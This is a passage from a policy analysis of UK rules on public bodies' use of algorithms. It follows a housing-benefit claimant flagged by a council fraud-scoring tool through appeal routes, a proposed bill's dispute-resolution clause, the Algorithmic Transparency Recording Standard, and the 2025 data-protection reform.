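The claimant could already challenge some of the council's decisions about her. If the council decided she was not entitled to housing benefit, she could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, normally within one month. The tribunal is independent and free to use, and it can replace the council's decision with its own. It would look at her actual earnings and household, so she could win without proving anything about the algorithm. But she could not appeal against the score or the decision to investigate her, and the tribunal could not order the council to stop using the tool.

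She could complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, also for free, about delay, poor record-keeping or unfair treatment during the investigation. The ombudsman can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in procedure, and councils almost always comply even though the recommendations do not bind them. It usually declines cases that a tribunal could decide. If her complaint were about a government department, she would generally have to ask an MP to refer it to the Parliamentary Ombudsman.

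A person can also use judicial review to challenge the system itself. The High Court can decide whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, and it can quash a decision, though it usually sends the matter back for the body to decide again. In 2020 Ed Bridges, supported by the campaign group Liberty, won a case in the Court of Appeal against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. A claimant must apply promptly, and within three months at most, must get the court's permission, and risks paying the other side's costs, so few people would bring a case over a benefit investigation that ended with no action.

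### What clause 9 would have added

Clause 9 would have required the Secretary of State to ensure that people could challenge a decision, or obtain redress for it, through an "independent dispute resolution service". It also covered a "class of decisions", which might have let shift workers bring a joint complaint about a pattern of false flags. The tribunal's individual appeals do not allow this. A cheap service able to examine the tool itself would have given people a middle option between an appeal about one award and a High Court case.

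However, clause 9 covered only decisions "made by" a system, while clause 2 also covered systems that inform or recommend decisions. If the officer decides to investigate the claimant, the council could argue that the tool made no decision and that clause 9 does not apply. The claimant could reply that the tool had in effect selected her, especially if Officer A reviewed her claim. A dispute service should not have to begin each case with that argument, and adding "or with the assistance of" after "made by" would have avoided it.

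The bill did not name the body that would run the service in clause 9, say what it could order, set a time limit or provide any funding. A minister might have claimed that the existing ombudsmen already met the requirement. Clause 10 covered regulations only under clauses 3, 4 and 5, so the minister could not have used it to fill in these details. The government could have paid for a service by contract, but a contract would not by itself have given the service power to overrule a council. The bill also did not say whether using the service would pause the one-month deadline for a tribunal appeal, so a claimant who tried the service first could have lost her right to appeal, which was the stronger remedy.

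The rest of the bill had a similar weakness because it created no regulator or penalties. Its duties would still have been legally binding. If the council had used the tool without an impact assessment, the claimant or a campaign group could have asked the High Court to declare this unlawful, and the ombudsman could have criticised the council. But someone outside the council would have had to discover and pursue the breach. In Canada, the Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that break its directive, without waiting for a member of the public to sue.

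## What the government relied on instead: the transparency standard and data-protection reform

Ministers thought the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) and data-protection law, which they were about to reform, already achieved most of the bill's aims.

### The government's case and Clement-Jones's reply

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch accepted that biased systems had undermined public trust. In her speech, available on Parallel Parliament, she said the government had made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory by policy "in the first instance" so that it could keep testing and revising the standard. The government had warned in an earlier written answer, also on Parallel Parliament, that putting the standard into law too soon might stop it keeping up with the technology.

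This argument has some merit. The government has revised the ATRS several times since 2022 and can change the template whenever it likes, whereas under the bill a change to the prescribed form of a record would have needed regulations and a vote in both Houses. But Parliament could have left the template to officials and still made publication a legal duty. Ministers can also end a policy without asking Parliament. In July 2026 the new government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been running the ATRS, as Saran reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026). Nothing suggests that ministers have dropped the mandate.

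Jones also argued that the ATRS overlapped "considerably" with the impact assessment in the bill. One field in the ATRS template covers risks and what the public body has done about them. In another, the tool's owners explain how they know it was the right one to use, and whether they needed an algorithm at all. Data-protection law also requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the council's fraud tool would probably need one.

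These measures overlap with the bill's assessment but leave out its hardest parts. A department fills in its own ATRS record, and nobody outside has to check the tool's accuracy or test it for bias. Organisations also carry out their own data-protection assessments, and the law does not require them to publish the results.

Her third argument was that people could already challenge solely automated decisions and complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can investigate and impose large penalties. These existing arrangements provided stronger enforcement than the bill, which had no regulator or penalties of its own.

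Clement-Jones called the government's position "a dangerous confidence" and warned that public trust can collapse without notice, as it did when 3.3 million people opted out of sharing their NHS data. At third reading on 7 February 2025, he pointed out that the ATRS lacked impact assessments, a requirement for human oversight, a transparency register and a ban on systems that nobody can scrutinise.

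Most of that list is accurate. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a written answer from the minister Ian Murray, confirms that records must describe human oversight, but a department could comply by stating truthfully that no human reviews the tool's output. It could also publish a good record of a system whose supplier refuses to let anyone test it. Clement-Jones's point about the register is weaker, since the government does keep a public repository of ATRS records. However, the repository lists tools and does not oblige authorities to give notice of the decisions they use them for, which the bill would have required.

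Lord Leong, replying for the government that day, pointed to a plan published on 21 January for the Government Digital Service to test models and products rigorously before release. The plan came closer than the ATRS to the outside scrutiny the bill proposed. But he described the testing as a service on offer, so departments might not have to use it.

### What a record contains and who must publish one

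The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. The first is a short description for the general public, and the second gives specialists more detail, including the data behind the tool. Jones told Viscount Camrose in a letter of 6 January 2025, which UK Parliament has published, that records also cover governance and safeguards and give contact details for the team responsible.

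The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out who must publish. It came out on 17 December 2024, four days after the second reading debate and more than ten months after the previous government announced the mandate. It binds ministerial and non-ministerial departments. It also binds arm's-length bodies (agencies and similar organisations that carry out government work at some distance from ministers) if they provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The first phase covered 16 ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs.

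Ministers gave Parliament different accounts of whether the ATRS was mandatory for local authorities. Jones told the Lords that it was only recommended outside central government. Eight weeks later Clement-Jones complained that it did not cover local authorities or police forces, and Leong answered that the mandate focused first on the largest departments, some 85 arm's-length bodies "and local authorities".

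The policy limits the mandate to central government, though it states an intention to extend it, so Leong was wrong about local authorities. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* likewise describes the ATRS as recommended for the broader public sector. The council in the running example could therefore start scoring benefit claims without publishing a record. Police forces can also choose whether to publish records. DSIT's *Response* to a freedom of information request listed only two police records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands.

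Some councils publish voluntarily, but those that would rather not explain their tools don't have to. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) highlights Camden Council's RentSense, which identifies tenants falling behind on rent. Clement-Jones had complained about secretive tools like this in social housing, so RentSense is a useful example of a council being open about one.

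For the bodies it binds, the policy covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact with the public directly. One of its examples is a benefit-eligibility score. It excludes models that only support broad policy-making, and civil servants' occasional use of an AI assistant to summarise meetings. Coverage can depend on how a technology is used. Software that reads handwriting is not covered when it digitises an archive, but it is covered when it processes application forms, because it might misread some applicants' handwriting more often than others'.

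The mandate also applies to tools departments already use, including live pilots, which made it stronger than the bill on this point. The Home Office's deportation-ranking tool, which was too old for the bill to cover, appears to meet the test for an ATRS record.

Departments can leave out of a record anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. For instance, if details would help people evade a fraud-detection tool, the department can describe the tool's data in general terms. It can withhold the whole record only in the rare cases where even confirming that the tool exists would be harmful. The policy warns against interpreting commercial confidentiality too broadly and tells buyers to make their transparency requirements clear when they invite bids.

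Even a full record would not explain why the claimant scored 82, because it describes the tool and contains nothing about individuals. But she could learn from it that the tool exists and what kinds of data it uses, which might be enough for her to ask the right questions.

### How well departments have complied

In December 2024 Clement-Jones counted nine records under the transparency standard, six from the launch and three published since. The Public Law Project had found more than 55 automated systems in government by October 2023, so the gap between systems in use and published records was already large. Lord Knight of Weymouth, speaking from the government benches, said departments were not registering tools as required.

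The debate seems to have come just as publication was picking up. The government published 14 records on 17 December and another 10 around the end of January 2025, which would make 33 on Clement-Jones's count. Leong admitted that visible progress had been "slow for some time". By April 2026 the total had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

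The same article reports that the government met its target of publishing records for all the tools departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded arm's-length bodies, tools that departments had failed to identify and tools introduced later. Yet *Working in the open*, part of the government's digital roadmap, promised that meeting the target would give "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

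In February 2026 Murray told Parliament that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in use across government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The 125 records are a big improvement on nine, but without that total nobody can say whether they cover nearly all the tools that need a record or a small fraction of them.

Murray said the government enforces the mandate through its digital spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives the money. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. Teams whose spending requests get a high risk rating or the strictest level of control must explain how they will comply, but those that answer "no" must give a reason and are not automatically rejected. These checks also do little about a tool that needs no new money,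 or a team that promises a record and never publishes it.

Canada's experience suggests that a legal duty would not have guaranteed better compliance. But under such a duty, a campaign group could have taken a breach to court. Under the current arrangement, the group can complain, and the department can reply that it will publish its record later.

### What changed in data-protection law

Before the reform, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person had given explicit consent. It also had to provide safeguards. Jones explained in her letter that these included intervention by a competent person with the authority to correct a wrong outcome.

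The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Its replacement rules, Articles 22A to 22D, took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under the new rules, an organisation can generally automate a significant decision without fitting into one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, which for a council might be its public task of administering benefits. The change probably matters less to councils than to companies, because a council acting under benefits legislation could often have argued that the law already authorised its decision.

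Stricter limits remain for special-category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. An organisation that uses such data for a solely automated significant decision needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contractual need or legal authority. These limits would apply if the council's tool used a claimant's medical records to stop her housing benefit automatically, but normally not if it used her postcode, even if that was a good predictor of her ethnicity.

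An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Clement-Jones called the reform a watering down of Article 22. It does loosen the limits on when automation is allowed, but these safeguards are much like the old ones.

The Act also helped address rubber-stamping by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as a fraud score does. The old Article 22 did not define "solely", so Jones could reasonably say that the reform made it harder to disguise an automated decision with a cursory human check. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer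 must spend or what evidence they must read, but ministers can set out in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful.

### What the claimant would get

The safeguards would do little for the council's claimant. They do not apply if the benefits officer reads her file and considers the score before opening an investigation, because that is meaningful human involvement. The council could also argue that opening an investigation is not a significant decision, since her benefit continues while it checks her earnings. The bill required neither full automation nor a significant effect, so if the system were new, it would have entitled her to an explanation in all three situations below.

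| What happens after the high score | Safeguards for solely automated decisions | Explanation under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| An officer examines the file and opens an investigation | Do not apply | Required |
| An officer approves the flag without opening the file | Apply only if starting an investigation is a significant decision | Required |
| The tool suspends her payments by itself | Apply | Required |

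She would have most trouble with the second row. She would need evidence of rubber-stamping, such as how often final decisions matched the system's recommendations, which the council could have worked out from the logs the bill would have required. Data-protection law requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles, but it does not specifically require a log comparing each recommendation with the final decision.

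Other parts of data-protection law apply however the council makes its decision. The council must use accurate data and treat her fairly. She can normally ask for a copy of the information it holds about her, and if the tool has the wrong employer on file, she can have the error corrected.

A housing-benefit claimant may not be able to find out her risk score. Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018 lets councils and other housing-benefit authorities withhold risk classifications used to detect fraud against public funds, if disclosing them would stop the system from working effectively. Jones did not mention this exemption when she told the Lords that data-protection law broadly covered the bill's proposals. This is a serious gap in her argument, because benefit fraud scores were among Clement-Jones' main complaints.

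### The attempt to amend the Act

Clement-Jones proposed amendments to the government's data bill, and Lord Knight suspected that they shared some text with Clement-Jones's own bill. The amendments did not get the main protections in his bill into law. The Act contains no duty to publish ATRS records, no algorithmic impact assessment and no independent dispute service. It requires organisations to give people "information" about solely automated decisions, which is less than the personalised explanation in clause 5 of his bill.

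The government promised an ICO code on automated decisions in the public and private sectors, which Clement-Jones welcomed in February 2025. A good code could settle much of what the Act leaves open, such as whether an officer who approves 99% of flags after a few seconds on each is meaningfully involved. But it could not extend the safeguards to decisions with meaningful human involvement, because the Act excludes those decisions. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights still thought the law needed "greater clarity" for the safeguards to work in practice, and it shared Baroness Hamwee's doubts about relying on a human in the loop.

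### New calls for legislation in 2026

On 3 September 2026 the digital rights group Open Rights Group launched *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026) with support from Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs (Open Rights Group, *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*). The report recommends assessments before deployment and regular audits, both of which were in Clement-Jones's bill. It goes further than the bill by recommending that high-risk systems need fresh approval after a fixed period, that public bodies have to report incidents, possibly through the ATRS, and that an independent authority be able to stop a system from being used at all.

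Mackenzie-Gray Scott is sceptical of relying on individuals to enforce the rules. He argues that telling someone an AI system was involved in her case does little good if she must then work out whether its use was lawful and persuade officials to act. This is a strong objection to the government's reliance on data-protection rights, and it also applies to parts of the bill. A claimant with a wrong score may never suspect it, while an auditor with access to thousands of cases could spot a pattern of errors. The claimant would still need a way to get her own case corrected, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott accepts that individual rights can play a part if they are not the main safeguard.

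He reports more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts worth £3.35 billion. Many of these may be for tools outside the ATRS, such as office software, and others may belong to councils and other bodies that the mandate does not bind. Comparing the number of contracts with the 125 ATRS records therefore does not show that over 90% of tools are missing.

Eleven days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its own report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee called for an AI bill that would set stricter duties for riskier systems, ban some uses outright, and require organisations to say when and how they use AI that can significantly affect people. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the bodies that use their systems. Unlike Clement-Jones's bill, the committee's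 proposed bill would regulate developers directly, which would help small councils with little bargaining power.

The government had two months to respond. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, and the group joined others in a protest letter to the Prime Minister. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek international agreement on AI safeguards before introducing dedicated domestic legislation. They hope to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree common standards for increasingly capable AI systems. Such standards could matter a great deal for the most advanced models, but they are unlikely to cover in much detail how an English council scores housing-benefit claims.
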